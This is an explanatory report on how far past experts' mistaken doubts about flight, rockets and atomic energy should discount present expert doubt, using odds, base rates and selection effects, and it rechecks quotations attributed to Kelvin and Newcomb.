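# How reliable is reasoning from past skeptics being wrong about technology?

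## What is the argument from past doubters, and who makes it?

The argument from past doubters is that people, including experts, wrongly doubted earlier inventions, so we should discount doubts about a new one. Supporters of a new technology often make this argument to people who doubt it.

P. E. Cleator, co-founder and first president of the British Interplanetary Society, used this argument to defend space travel in the 1930s. In his book *Rockets Through Space*, he asked readers to put prejudice aside and remember that people had once thought heavier-than-air flight impossible. The book was reviewed in *Nature* on 14 March 1936 by a writer whom Darling, in *Cleator, P(hilip) E(llaby) (1908–1994)*, identifies as the astronomer Richard van der Riet Woolley. He found the whole scheme "essentially impracticable." Of the comparison with flight, he wrote that "an analogy such as this may be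 misleading," and he believed that this one was.

Arthur C. Clarke, the science-fiction writer, described what happened next in a 1962 chapter, which the website Fabius Maximus reprinted as *Arthur C. Clarke warns us about bold confident predictions* (2017). Twenty years after the review, Woolley arrived in England as the new Astronomer Royal, and when reporters asked him about space travel he called it "utter bilge". In May 1957, a veteran of Cleator's society replied in *Going Up*, a Spectator review of books on spaceflight. The reviewer cited the same precedent, that Simon Newcomb, an even greater astronomer, had ruled out flight just before the Wright brothers took off. Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, went into orbit that October.

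### The steps and the three strengths

Written out in full, the argument has five steps:

1. Experts said that X would not come.
2. X came.
3. Experts now say that Y will not come.
4. The doubts about Y resemble the doubts about X.
5. So the doubts about Y deserve less weight than they would otherwise get.

People who argue this way tend to leave the fourth step unstated, which is the one Woolley attacked. Philosophers have studied a closely related argument with the same structure, in which a speaker with an unpopular theory compares himself to Galileo before the Inquisition. Finocchiaro (2015), in *The Argument Form “Appeal to Galileo”*, follows the French scholar Marianne Doury in treating this as an appeal to precedent, which is a kind of argument from analogy. He adds that the speaker usually needs a further argument to show that the two cases are alike, and that anyone who makes the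 comparison has a duty to get the history right.

The fifth step is vague, and some people draw much stronger conclusions from it than others. Suppose a listener who knows little about a new kind of battery gives it a 30 per cent chance of reaching the shops. A panel of chemists then puts the chance at 5 per cent. A listener who trusts the panel completely lowers the estimate to 5 per cent.

The mildest conclusion is that expert doubt is not proof, so the chemists' doubts don't rule out the battery. One past mistake by experts is enough to support this. A stronger conclusion is that experts have misjudged new technologies often enough that the listener should discount their doubt, lowering the estimate only part of the way, perhaps from 30 per cent to 15. The strongest conclusion is that expert doubt is a sign that the technology will succeed, so the listener should end up above 30 per cent,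 more confident than if the chemists had said nothing.

The reverse argument, from past hype, is that people promised X and were wrong, so we should discount promises about Y. It has the same five steps, with promises in place of doubts, and comes in the same three strengths. The weakest version is that an inventor's confidence doesn't guarantee success, the next is that inventors' promises deserve a discount, and the strongest is that loud promises are themselves a bad sign. Throughout this report, "doubters" are people who said that a technology would not come, or not by a given date, and "enthusiasts" are people who said that it would.

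### Four kinds of doubt

"Experts doubted it" can cover several quite different claims. Imagine a company that wants to run a passenger ferry on wave power alone.

- An impossibility doubt is the claim that something cannot be done at all. An engineer says that no machine will ever drive a loaded ferry with energy from the waves.
- A method doubt is the claim that something cannot be done by the approach now being tried. A second engineer says that the floats the company has bolted to the hull will never supply enough power, though some other design might.
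- A timing doubt is the claim that something will not be done by a stated date. A journalist says that no such ferry will carry passengers before 2040.
- A value doubt is the claim that something may work but will not be worth its cost or be widely used. A harbour master expects the ferry to sail, at three times the price of a diesel one, and expects no port to buy it.

If the ferry sails in 2045 on a design nobody had thought of, the doubter who called it impossible was wrong, and the journalist and the doubter who questioned the method were right. We can't tell whether the harbour master was right until the accounts are available.

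Real doubts rarely fit so neatly into one category. Vannevar Bush, who had run American wartime science, told a Senate committee in December 1945 that a 3,000-mile rocket able to land an atomic bomb on a chosen city was "impossible for many years". He used the word "impossible", but his claim was about timing, and he gave no date. Soviet engineers flew a rocket of that range in 1957. Readers can disagree about whether twelve years counts as "many", so Clarke could list Bush among the failed prophets and a defender of Bush could reasonably object.

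People who argue about such records also use three terms from forecasting. A base rate is how often something happens across a class of similar cases. If 60 of every 100 new restaurants in a town close within five years, then 60 per cent is the sensible starting estimate of the chance that a restaurant opening tomorrow will close within five years. A forecaster can then raise or lower that estimate based on details such as the menu and the cook.

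The class of past cases used for comparison is called the reference class, and people often disagree about which one to use. The wave ferry belongs among new ship engines, wave-power schemes, projects that experts called impossible, and projects that companies promised to investors. Each class may have its own base rate. Supporters who argue from past doubters in effect choose the class of things that experts called impossible, while opponents who argue from past hype choose the class of things that somebody promised.

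A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the forecaster's stated probabilities imply, so that about one in ten of the events given a 10 per cent chance occur. A single event therefore cannot show that a forecaster who gave it a 10 per cent chance was bad. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi called a nuclear chain reaction a "remote possibility" and, when colleagues pressed him, put the chance at 10 per cent. *Failures in technology forecasting* (2020), a reply to two writers who cite the remark as a blunder, points out that this may have been the one time in ten, and that only a fair sample of Fermi's other forecasts could show whether he was well calibrated.

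### Who makes the argument, and how strongly

The most quoted form of the argument is Arthur C. Clarke's first law, which appeared in 1962 as "Clarke's Law", according to SF Encyclopedia's *Clarke's Laws*. It states that when "a distinguished but elderly scientist" calls an idea possible, he is "almost certainly right", and when he calls it impossible, he is "very probably wrong". In an extract that Fabius Maximus posted as *Arthur C. Clarke* (2017), Clarke defined "elderly" as over thirty in physics, mathematics and astronautics, and wrote that scientists past fifty were fit only for board meetings. His tone is joking, but he also called the law a "fact of observation" and had a theory to explain it.

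Clarke argued that doubters fail in two ways. A failure of nerve occurs when an expert has the relevant facts but won't accept the conclusion they lead to. His example is the astronomer J. W. Campbell, who calculated in 1941 that a rocket would need to weigh a million tons at take-off for every pound it carried to the Moon and back. Clarke put the true figure at very roughly one ton. Campbell's mathematics was sound, but he had assumed a wasteful path and an acceleration so gentle that the rocket would burn most of its fuel fighting gravity near the ground. A failure of imagination occurs when the decisive fact is still undiscovered and the expert does not allow for it. In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte wrote that nobody could ever learn the chemical make-up of the heavenly bodies, but the spectroscope later made it possible to determine this from their light.

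Clarke's law comes close to the reversal, since it holds that when an eminent scientist calls something impossible, it is probably possible. But the law covers only claims of impossibility, and something possible may still never happen. Clarke closed that gap with a separate, much bolder claim that anything theoretically possible will be achieved in practice, however difficult, if people want it enough. That condition makes the claim hard to refute, because one can always say of a technology that never came that people did not want it enough. Clarke also accepted some doubts, dismissing perpetual motion as a "wild-and-woolly dream".

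Kevin Kelly, who writes about technology on his blog The Technium, makes a related claim even more starkly: "Any believable prediction will be wrong. Any correct prediction will be unbelievable." Taken literally, this means that a prediction must be unbelievable to be correct. It doesn't follow that unbelievable predictions are correct, and many are false.

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, uses the argument far more carefully in *The Precipice* (2020), a book about risks that could destroy humanity's future. He cites the doubters of flight and of atomic energy and concludes that when eminent scientists confidently dismiss a technology, we have reason to be sceptical of it, but not to bet our lives against it, because "their track record just isn't good enough for that". His argument depends heavily on how catastrophic a mistake would be. In an interview, *#72* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris,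 2020), he put the risk of losing humanity's whole future this century at about one in six. His footnotes include the same reasoning from Isidor Rabi, who was present when Fermi gave his ten per cent estimate and answered that ten per cent is not remote if it means that we may die of it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of artificial intelligence, uses much the same history for a different purpose in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, an essay announced in MIRI's *october 2017 newsletter* (2017). Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means a machine with abilities as broad as a person's. Some researchers held that AGI was too distant to prepare for and that they would start when it came near. Yudkowsky replied that they would never get an agreed signal that it was near. He argued that a fire alarm is useful because it makes it socially safe to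 leave the building, and he expected the signs of AGI to stay open to dispute.

One of Eliezer Yudkowsky's five arguments comes from history. He writes that major inventions have very often still seemed decades away five years before they arrived, even to scientists in the inner circle, and he names Fermi and Wilbur Wright as examples. Three of his other arguments explain why that might be so. The date of an invention depends on what the best-informed people know, while everyone else judges by average knowledge. Researchers feel how hard the work is with today's tools and forget that the tools will improve. And he thinks most people who talk of distant dates aren't using any model of progress. He also describes a conference panel whose members mostly agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them for the least impressive feat that they were very confident nobody could achieve within two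 years. After a silence, two of them tentatively suggested a robot that empties a dishwasher without breaking anything and a score of 80 or 90 per cent on Winograd schemas, which test the ability to work out what a pronoun refers to.

Yudkowsky argues that the doubter's state of mind, roughly "I don't see how to do the thing", feels the same two years before an invention as it does fifty years before, so the doubt is nearly useless as a guide to the date. This takes the discount almost to its limit for doubts about timing in particular. He rules out the reversal by granting that people also said "fifty years" when the invention was fifty years away, and he is nearly as critical of people who say that AGI is close.

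A commenter immediately answered his essay with the argument from past hype. In a MetaFilter forum thread with the same title as the essay, zabuni (2017) asked whether AI hadn't had "the exact opposite problem", since it had been said to be ten years away for longer than zabuni had been alive.

### The classic replies

The best-known reply is Carl Sagan's. *Bozo Quotes*, from Today in Science History, traces it to his book *Broca's Brain*, where the astronomer observed that people had laughed at Columbus, Fulton and the Wright brothers, then added, "But they also laughed at Bozo the clown." Some geniuses were laughed at, but that doesn't mean everyone who is laughed at is a genius. The longer quotation on Quotewise shows that Sagan was discussing "borderline beliefs", whose defenders like to cite ridiculed geniuses. His remark refutes the claim that ridicule proves an idea right, but it leaves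 open whether skeptics' doubts should be discounted, and by how much.

*They laughed at Galileo*, a 2008 post on a University of Richmond blog, also disputes the premise. The writer argues that the establishment almost never ridicules a lone genius who turns out to be right. The writer can think of only one possible modern case, Alfred Wegener and continental drift, and notes that physicists took Einstein seriously more or less from the start.

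Critics call the habit that annoyed Sagan the "Galileo gambit". Logically Fallacious' *Galileo Fallacy* describes it as arguing that because another claim once seemed ridiculous and proved right, a claim that seems ridiculous now is true "or should be given more credibility". This definition covers discounting the skeptics' doubts as well as reversing them, so Ord would come close to committing a fallacy under it.

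Finocchiaro is wary of the charge because, he writes, nobody in their right mind treats near-universal rejection as a decisive reason to believe something, so critics of that reasoning are mostly attacking a straw man. In the French television debates that Doury studied, about thirty broadcasts from 1988 to 1993 on astrology and similar subjects, speakers often wanted only a suspension of judgement. One of them, the astrologer Élisabeth Teissier, told an astronomer that he reminded her of Lord Kelvin denying that aeroplanes could fly. The astronomer answered that the two things were unrelated, much as Woolley had answered Cleator. Finocchiaro considers this the proper reply because it addresses whether the analogy holds.

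Even a request for an open mind can do harm. In 1988 the immunologist Jacques Benveniste reported that an antibody solution still affected blood cells after being diluted until none of the original molecules could remain. *Nature* published the paper against the advice of its referees. Doury thinks the editor, John Maddox, was afraid of looking like one of Galileo's inquisitors. Investigators from the journal then visited the laboratory, and the effect disappeared when the researchers didn't know which samples were which.

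Opponents in Doury's debates also countered with precedents of their own, naming discoveries that scientists believed for a time and then abandoned, such as the N-rays of the French physicist Prosper Blondlot. Doury saw a practical weakness in this reply because no failed discovery is nearly as famous as Galileo's trial.

Benedict Evans, who writes about the technology industry, grants in his essay *Not even wrong* that people dismissed aircraft, telephones and personal computers as toys, but he points out that plenty of other things looked like toys and stayed toys. He calls "that looks like a toy" and "people always say that" "equal and opposite fallacies" with no predictive value. He argues that a forecaster needs a theory of why the thing will get better, or why it will not.

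Evans compares two expensive toys. The Wright Flier flew about 200 metres, and the Bell Rocket Belt, a jet pack of the 1960s, flew for 21 seconds. Nothing in principle stopped the Flier from improving, and Louis Blériot flew across the English Channel six years later. The Rocket Belt burned almost a litre of fuel a second, so half an hour in the air would take nearly two tonnes, which nobody can carry on their back. Evans points out that engineers knew this in 1962, so the difference could be seen at the time. He asks for the same kind of theory about customers, covering who would use a technology if it became cheap and good, and how their habits would have to change.

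Ord thinks the record of eminent doubters is itself a reason to trust the next one less, before anybody has examined the engineering. Evans gives that record no weight.

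## When does a past mistake by doubters count as evidence?

Bayes' rule, a theorem about how much evidence should change a probability, lets us work out when doubters' past mistakes matter and how much.

### Doubt as evidence

The rule is easiest to use with odds, which compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it doesn't. A technology with a 20 per cent chance of success has odds of 20 to 80, or 1 to 4. When a listener learns that experts doubt the technology, the rule is:

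odds of success after hearing the doubt = odds of success before × likelihood ratio

likelihood ratio = P(doubted | succeeds) ÷ P(doubted | fails)

Whether expert doubt is evidence about a technology's success depends only on how often experts doubt technologies that succeed compared with those that fail. This is the ratio P(doubted | succeeds) / P(doubted | fails). If experts doubt both equally often, the ratio is 1 and their doubt shouldn't change anyone's estimate of the technology's chance of success. Their doubt should lower the estimate if they doubt failures more often (a ratio below 1) and raise it if they doubt successes more often (a ratio above 1).

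The three versions of the argument from past doubters therefore correspond to different values of one ratio, which is how likely chemists are to doubt a success divided by how likely they are to doubt a failure. The listener who gave the new battery a 30 per cent chance started with odds of 3 to 7. Accepting the chemists' 5 per cent implies a ratio of about 0.12, meaning that chemists are about eight times as likely to doubt a failure as a success. Stopping at 15 per cent implies a ratio of about 0.41. Ending above 30 per cent makes sense only if the ratio is above 1, meaning that chemists are more likely to doubt successes than failures.

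An expert's dismissal of a technology could make it more likely by provoking someone to develop it. Ord mentions in a footnote that Ernest Rutherford's dismissal of atomic energy annoyed the physicist Leo Szilard into looking for a way to release it, which helped prove Rutherford wrong. Michael Aird discussed the case in *Failures in technology forecasting*, where a commenter pointed out that if expert denials regularly backfired like this, the biggest risks would come from whatever experts dismissed most firmly. Aird replied that this probably happens in some cases, but that he expected the effect to be much smaller than those of random error and experts' weak tendency to be right.

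### Eighteen embarrassing quotations

Imagine 100 proposed technologies, of which 20 succeed and 80 fail. Experts reject 18 of the successes and 72 of the failures. Afterwards, anyone can collect 18 quotations from experts who said that a now familiar technology would never work.

But the experts rejected 90 technologies and 72 of those failed, so their rejections were right 80 per cent of the time. Defenders of the experts could cite that figure just as critics cite the 18 mistakes. Neither figure shows how much weight to give the next rejection. The experts rejected 90 per cent of the successes and 90 per cent of the failures, so the likelihood ratio is 1. A rejected technology succeeds 18 times in 90, or 20 per cent of the time, which is the same rate as for the whole set. Rejecting nine technologies in ten at random would do about as well.

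Now suppose the experts reject 8 of the 20 successes and 72 of the 80 failures. The ratio is 0.4 divided by 0.9, or about 0.44. Multiplying odds of 1 to 4 by 0.44 gives odds of 1 to 9, or a 10 per cent chance of success. Counting directly gives the same answer, since 8 of the 80 rejected technologies succeeded. Of the 20 technologies these experts accepted, 12 succeeded, or 60 per cent. A listener should therefore take their opinion seriously, even though eight of their rejections could also be quoted later as mistakes.

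To work out the ratio, a historian needs four numbers, which are how many successes and how many failures the experts rejected, and how many of each they accepted. A list of refuted doubters gives only the number of rejected successes. The same 18 quotations could come from very different groups of experts, as the invented figures below show. In every row, a fifth of the technologies succeed.

| Experts' habit | Successes they rejected | Failures they rejected | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a rejected technology succeeds |
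|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject nearly everything | 18 of 20 | 72 of 80 | 1 | 20% |
| Reject successes more readily than failures | 18 of 20 | 40 of 80 | 1.8 | 31% |
| Reject failures far more readily than successes | 18 of 200 | 720 of 800 | 0.1 | 2.4% |

The missing numbers are also hard to collect, because few people record that an expert in 1910 correctly dismissed a now-forgotten machine, or that an expert expected the refrigerator to sell.

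The argument from past hype has the same gap. Suppose enthusiasts predicted success for all 20 of the technologies that succeeded and 40 of the 80 that failed. A critic could truthfully say that two thirds of their predictions were wrong. But 33 per cent of the technologies they backed succeeded, compared with 20 per cent of the whole set. In this example, enthusiasts' backing is evidence in a technology's favour, even though most of the technologies they back fail.

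The count also depends on how the historian records each doubt. Recording a doubt about timing as a claim that the technology would never come may add a false entry to the list of mistakes. Excuses can distort the count just as badly. One commenter on *Failures in technology forecasting* complained that a defender of experts can nearly always find a reason not to count a failed prediction as a serious one. The fair course is to set the rules for counting before looking at the outcomes, and to apply them both to doubts that proved right and to those that proved wrong.

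### Who picked the cases?

Even a historian who gives up on the full count and looks only at how often expert doubts proved wrong needs to consider where the examples come from. Cases that weren't picked at random can distort the result. This distortion is called a selection effect.

A reader who has no idea how often expert doubts prove wrong might start with a uniform prior, which treats every error rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely. If the reader then draws four old doubts at random from a large archive and all four turn out to be wrong, the expected error rate is the number of errors plus one, divided by the number of draws plus two, which gives 5/6, or about 83 per cent. The chance that the true rate is below one half is only about 3 per cent, so four random cases would be strong evidence against the doubters.

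Suppose somebody searches an archive of 1,000 forecasts for errors and prints four of them. If experts were wrong 1 per cent of the time, the archive would hold about ten errors, and the chance of finding at least four would be about 99 per cent. If experts were wrong 99 per cent of the time, the chance would be practically 100 per cent. The four printed errors therefore hardly help a reader tell excellent experts from hopeless ones. If the four forecasts had been drawn at random and all were wrong, they would be overwhelming evidence for the 99 per cent error rate over the 1 per cent rate, because the chance of four errors in four draws is 96 per cent at the higher rate and one in a hundred million at the lower.

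Aird, who posted under the name MichaelA, makes this statistical objection to Ord and Yudkowsky. Their cases are Rutherford on atomic energy, Fermi on the chain reaction, nuclear engineering in general (Yudkowsky's addition) and Wilbur Wright on flight. Aird guesses that the two writers looked for failed forecasts, already knew of these from earlier searches by people making the same point, or chose the suitable ones from a larger set. He says he is calling the samples biased, not the writers. He also notes that the computer scientist Stuart Russell used the same small set of cases. He thinks the three probably influenced one another, but another possible explanation is that clear-cut failures by relevant experts are hard to find. He calls this speculation and says he hasn't done the search that would test it.

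Despite Aird's objection, even hand-picked cases count against the belief that experts almost never err. If experts were wrong only once in 1,000 forecasts, the archive would hold about one error, and the chance of finding four or more would be roughly 2 per cent. Aird accepts this. He says the cases shouldn't change anyone's mind by much unless that person began by thinking that "Experts are almost certainly right", and he allows that many people do.

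He also quotes the researcher Luke Muehlhauser, who complains that both sides of the debate over long-range forecasting do this. Writers who think it is feasible list a few old forecasts that look prescient, and writers who think it is hopeless list a few that failed badly, but neither list is enough to settle whether it is feasible.

### Three replies to Aird

Daniel Kokotajlo, who commented on the essay, answered that even cherry-picked anecdotes are useful if they come from a small enough set. If there have been only 100 important technological advances, and aeroplanes and nuclear weapons are two of them, then at least 2 per cent of important advances caught almost the whole world by surprise, however the examples were chosen. Kokotajlo thought that both might belong among the top 20, in which case the minimum for that group would be 10 per cent.

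Aird accepted the point and said he would have included it had he thought of it. He added that it applies to the most important technologies, which are the ones that concern Ord and Yudkowsky, though he reads both as sometimes making the claim about technology in general. Kokotajlo's list also contains only inventions that arrived, so it gives a minimum for the chance that experts will miss a major invention, given that one is coming. To estimate the chance that something experts dismiss is coming, we would also need to count the technologies that never arrived. And people may be surprised by an invention because nobody had considered it, which is different from experts considering it and rejecting it.

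Such a lower bound is still useful when planning for a rare disaster. Kokotajlo also suggested a less biased sample, a set of advances that the research group AI Impacts had collected because each broke sharply with an earlier trend. One could count how many of them surprised experts at the time. He admitted that sharp breaks are probably more surprising than the average invention, but AI Impacts had not selected them for having proved experts wrong.

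Another commenter defended small samples with an example from Douglas Hubbard's book *How to Measure Anything*. A person with no feeling for grams can't say whether a jelly baby weighs closer to a tenth of a gram or a thousand grams, but weighing a single one from the packet removes most of that uncertainty. The commenter argued that finding even a few experts who confidently called something remote when it was months away similarly narrows the range of sensible theories a great deal.

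The arithmetic supports this for random draws. With a uniform prior, the expected error rate starts at one half. One random error raises it to two thirds, and three more raise it by the same amount again, to five sixths. But Hubbard's jelly baby is drawn from the packet at random. If a friend had picked out the heaviest one, we would learn the maximum weight in that packet and much less about the average. Aird agreed about the value of the first data point but answered that the real difficulty was whether the cases were representative, and he rewrote part of his essay to make that clearer.

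A different reply concerns Fermi, who said "remote possibility" and meant 10 per cent. Aird had treated this mainly as a failure of communication. The commenter answered that it makes very little difference to the public whether an expert estimates badly or describes a sound estimate in misleading words. If everyone who privately puts the chance at 10 per cent has a reason to say "remote", outsiders can't use expert statements to learn whether the technology is close. In terms of Bayes' rule, the word "remote" is weaker evidence than experts' private estimates would be when experts use it for one chance in ten as well as for one in a million. Aird replied that listeners can ask for a number, as Fermi's colleagues did, but conceded that experts often have strong incentives to avoid giving one.

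### The same quarrel about scientific theories

Philosophers have debated this kind of inference for more than a century. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science*, both the argument from past hype and the argument from past doubters appeared in a Paris dispute of 1895. The critic Ferdinand Brunetière wrote that science had not kept its promise to change the face of the world and was at least partly bankrupt. The physiologist Charles Richet's reply included an example of mistaken doubt. In 1823, Prevost and Dumas failed to isolate the colouring matter of the blood and wrote that this gave them "almost the certainty that one will never be able to find it". Forty years later, other researchers had isolated haemoglobin. Richet concluded that it is unreasonable to say of any scientific question that we will never answer it.

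The modern version uses the failures of past theories to cast doubt on present ones. In *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, Laudan (1981) attacked the view that a theory which predicts and explains well is probably close to the truth. He listed a dozen theories that did well in their day but relied on things we no longer believe in, such as phlogiston, the crystalline spheres of the old astronomers, and the aether that supposedly carried light. Augustin Fresnel's version of the aether theory, for example, implied that a bright spot should appear at the centre of a round object's shadow, and a test confirmed it. Laudan reckoned that for every successful theory whose central terms refer to real things, one could find half a dozen successful ones whose terms do not. Many readers have concluded that today's successful theories are probably false too, an argument philosophers call the pessimistic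 induction.

Lewis (2001), in *Why the pessimistic induction is a fallacy*, objected that the argument leaves out the base rate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with figures that can be expressed as counts. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 theories are true and all 20 succeed, while 5 per cent of the 980 false ones, or 49, succeed by luck. A historian would then find that 49 of the 69 successful theories, or 71 per cent, were false. Success is still a good test despite that ratio, since every true theory passes it and only one false theory in twenty does. Most of the successful theories are false because there were so many more false theories to begin with.

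Lewis thought that settling the matter would take "a thorough survey of past theories, true and false, successful and unsuccessful" (quoted in Magnus and Callender 2004, *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy*). Laudan's list covers only one of those four groups, the theories that were successful but false, and the page of embarrassing quotations is similarly limited to doubters who were wrong. Lewis thought the difficulty of such a survey might be why nobody had attempted one.

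Magnus and Callender find the same mistake in the opposing argument, that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories weren't roughly true. They compare it with a medical test that catches every case of a disease but gives a false alarm for 5 per cent of healthy people. If one person in 1,000 has the disease, about 51 of every 1,000 people tested will test positive, and only one of them will be ill. Likewise, a theory's success doesn't show that it is likely to be true unless we know the base rate of true theories.

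Even a perfectly random sample of settled doubts about technology would describe the present only if today's experts, and the inventions they are judging, resemble the earlier ones. Suppose somebody pours half the balls from one urn into another and then draws only from the second urn. The draws show the mix in the first urn only if the two mixes are the same. Historians have the same problem because they can draw only from the past. The argument from past doubters therefore has an unstated fourth step, that the doubts about Y resemble the doubts about X.

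Saatsi (2005), in *On the Pessimistic Induction and Two Fallacies*, asks how anyone would count the theories that were both false and unsuccessful, and whether to include only proposals by eminent scientists or everything in the journals. Counting failed inventions raises the same problem, and the choice changes the result. In the first example, experts rejected 18 successes and 72 failures among 100 technologies. Suppose a historian adds 400 perpetual-motion machines and similar contraptions, all of which the experts also rejected. The experts' rejections are now right 96 per cent of the time, and a rejected technology succeeds in under 4 per cent of cases instead of 20 per cent. But the likelihood ratio falls only from 1 to about 0.92. The experts are no better at telling a good prospect from a bad one, and nearly all the change comes from the historian's decision to include the contraptions.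 It would therefore be a mistake to apply the 4 per cent figure to a serious battery project.

A random sample can give a very different result. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Moti Mizrahi gathered 124 theories from various sources and picked 40 at random. Scientists still accepted 72 per cent of them, had abandoned 15 per cent and were debating 12 per cent, which is far from half a dozen failures for every success. His count has its own weakness, because it assumes that theories accepted today are true, which is the point in dispute.

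Henderson (2017), in *The no miracles argument and the base rate fallacy*, objects that the charge of ignoring base rates assumes the theory was drawn at random from a population, and argues that this assumption fails for the argument from the success of science. Similarly, a listener who has studied the battery's design is not judging a random draw from everything that chemists once rejected. The success rate of those rejected ideas is a starting point for a listener who knows nothing else, but it matters less as the listener learns more about this battery.

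Doubts about technology are much easier to check than doubts about theories. Magnus and Callender point out that a patient with a disease will eventually show symptoms, whereas we never get an independent check on whether a theory is true. A doubted machine is more like the patient, because eventually it works or the stated date passes. A forecast of "never" can stay open for a long time, but researchers can score many old forecasts, and several groups have done so.

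### What the mistakes do prove

Saatsi defends Laudan by arguing that his induction was meant to undermine the inference from a theory's success to its truth, not to show that present theories are probably false. The mildest version of the argument from past doubters also targets an inference, the one from "experts say it won't happen" to "it won't happen". A single genuine mistake by experts refutes the claim that this inference always holds. If the claim is only that there is a strong tendency for it to hold, a few mistakes don't refute it, but they do limit how strong the tendency can be.

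Experts' past mistakes limit how far their doubt should lower a technology's estimated chance of success. Suppose that chance is 20 per cent before experts say the technology will fail. For their doubt to cut it to one in a thousand, they would have to be about 250 times as likely to doubt a failure as a success. Even if they doubted every failure, they could have wrongly doubted only two major inventions in a list of 500. By Kokotajlo's count they wrongly doubted two in 100, which would cut the chance to about half a per cent, again assuming they doubted every failure. If they wrongly doubted two of the top 20, the chance would fall to about 2.4 per cent.

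So expert denial alone doesn't justify a probability near zero. Other evidence may, such as well-tested physics that forbids the machine, but then the listener is relying on the physics, and can check it. How much the remaining half a per cent matters depends on the stakes. An investor can ignore it, but someone in Ord's position, worrying about a technology that could end civilisation, can't. Both estimates assume that experts denied flight and atomic energy as the stories say, and Aird doubts parts of both stories.

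## Did the doubters of flight and atomic energy say what they are quoted as saying?

Lists of failed predictions usually include the sentence "Heavier-than-air flying machines are impossible", credited to the physicist Lord Kelvin in 1895. A list hosted by Bilkent University prints it without a source. In *The Wright Flyer*, a thread on the Straight Dope forum, a poster called Mr. Miskatonic compared the remarks about flight attributed to Kelvin. Only one had a source, an 1896 letter, and the poster thought it "much less laughable" in context.

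Pritchard's *Major B. F. S. Baden-Powell, Honorary Fellow* prints Kelvin's letter in full. Baden-Powell, an army officer who went up under his own man-lifting kites, had just become honorary secretary of the Aeronautical Society and invited leading scientists to join. Kelvin declined on 8 December 1896. He wrote that the kites had greatly interested him but that he had "not the smallest molecule of faith in aerial navigation other than ballooning", and that he expected no good results from any of the trials he had heard of.

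In his private note, Kelvin gave no reasons and no date, and he didn't use the word "impossible". He doubted the methods in the current trials and otherwise simply expressed disbelief. He went further in a 1902 newspaper interview, saying that no aeroplane would ever be practically successful. So Kelvin was wrong about flight, but the lists usually illustrate his error with a sentence that has no source.

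Baden-Powell forecast the opposite in April 1897. He wrote that aerial navigation would very probably feature in the next great war, and asked what Londoners would say when a hostile craft carrying dynamite hovered over St Paul's. German airships bombed London in 1915. He also confidently told a military audience that his kites would replace balloons for observation, but armies were still sending observers up in balloons during the First World War.

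### Newcomb's argument from scale

The astronomer Simon Newcomb set out his reasons at length, so his case is the easiest to check. The Bilkent list quotes him as calling flight by heavier-than-air machines "unpractical and insignificant, if not utterly impossible". That sentence is in neither his 1901 article nor the later essay he reprinted in a book.

In *Is the Airship Coming?* (*McClure's Magazine*, September 1901), Newcomb declined to answer yes or no. He wrote that if he said no, people would accuse him of setting limits to invention and remind him of earlier philosophers who had wrongly declared things impossible. The argument from past doubters was therefore already familiar, and Newcomb, who is now used as an example of such a doubter, was trying to rebut it. He thought "We have seen many wonders, therefore nothing is impossible" was a bad inference when applied to "a wonder long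 sought and never found".

Newcomb argued from history that somebody in 1801 trying to imagine the coming century's marvels would have pictured flying machines and missed the railway, the telegraph and the telephone. Problems people had worked on for ages, such as squaring the circle, tended to stay unsolved or to prove insoluble. He also cited a case in which the doubters were right. Congress had paid for a party to go to Texas and make rain by exploding dynamite in the sky, and enthusiasts had ridiculed the scientists who called the idea absurd.

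This amounts to choosing a reference class, and the choice was reasonable. One old problem that somebody finally solved doesn't refute a claim about most old problems. Newcomb's engineering was much weaker. His main argument was about size:

1. Build two flying machines exactly alike, except that one is twice as big in every dimension.
2. Volume, and therefore weight, grows as the cube of the dimensions, so the larger machine weighs eight times as much.
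3. Wing area grows as the square, so the larger machine has only four times the wing.
4. Each square foot of its wing must therefore hold up twice the weight.
5. The engine can't make up the difference, because its power grows more than fourfold but less than eightfold.
6. Smaller machines therefore have the advantage, and the smallest possible one will be the first to fly.

*The Prospects for Flying*, a newspaper summary from the time, confirms that Newcomb made the same argument in the *Independent* in October 1903. In the version he reprinted in 1906 in *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields of Popular Science*, he imagines a watch-sized machine that can fly around a room carrying a button. He says that if it were doubled in size, it might carry two or three buttons, but never more than four.

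Suppose the machine weighs 1 gram and its wings can lift 5 grams, enough to carry the 4-gram button. A version *s* times as large weighs *s*³ grams and its wings lift 5*s*² grams, so it can carry 5*s*² − *s*³ grams. At double size it can carry 12 grams, or three buttons. At three times the size it can carry 18 grams, and at four times, 16. At five times the size it can lift only its own weight, and any larger version can't take off.

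Newcomb concluded from this in 1901 that a machine able to carry even one man from place to place at will required "some new metal or some new force". This is the broadest kind of method doubt, since it rules out every approach that uses existing materials and engines but not those that depend on new discoveries. He allowed that the twentieth century might reveal forces that would carry people between continents faster than any bird. He also raised a value doubt, that flying from Boston to New York would hardly be quicker or cheaper than taking the train.

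The cube law is correct, and aircraft designers still have to account for it. But it shows only that each design has some maximum size. Newcomb never calculated that maximum for a machine of wood and cloth. He asked whether a machine of any size could support a human being, and wrote that "we may well hesitate" before saying yes.

The fourth step also assumes that both machines fly at the same speed. Lift depends on speed as well as area:

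lift = constant × wing area × speed²

Lift grows with the square of speed, so a wing can carry twice the weight per square foot by flying about 1.4 times as fast. Newcomb understood this by the time of the later essay, where he wrote that a flat surface ten feet square would bear a man at a few hundred feet per second. He then raised a different objection, that the pilot could never land, because without speed he "falls a dead mass". Yet the German engineer Otto Lilienthal had made well over a thousand glides without an engine before a crash killed him in 1896.

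The inventor Alexander Graham Bell also pointed out that a builder who wants a bigger machine can change the design, in effect adding more small machines instead of enlarging one. Newcomb called this "quite true" and limited his law to machines "on the same model throughout", then joked that enough hummingbirds could carry an excursion party. He had conceded most of the argument, since builders did not have to enlarge a watch-sized model in proportion.

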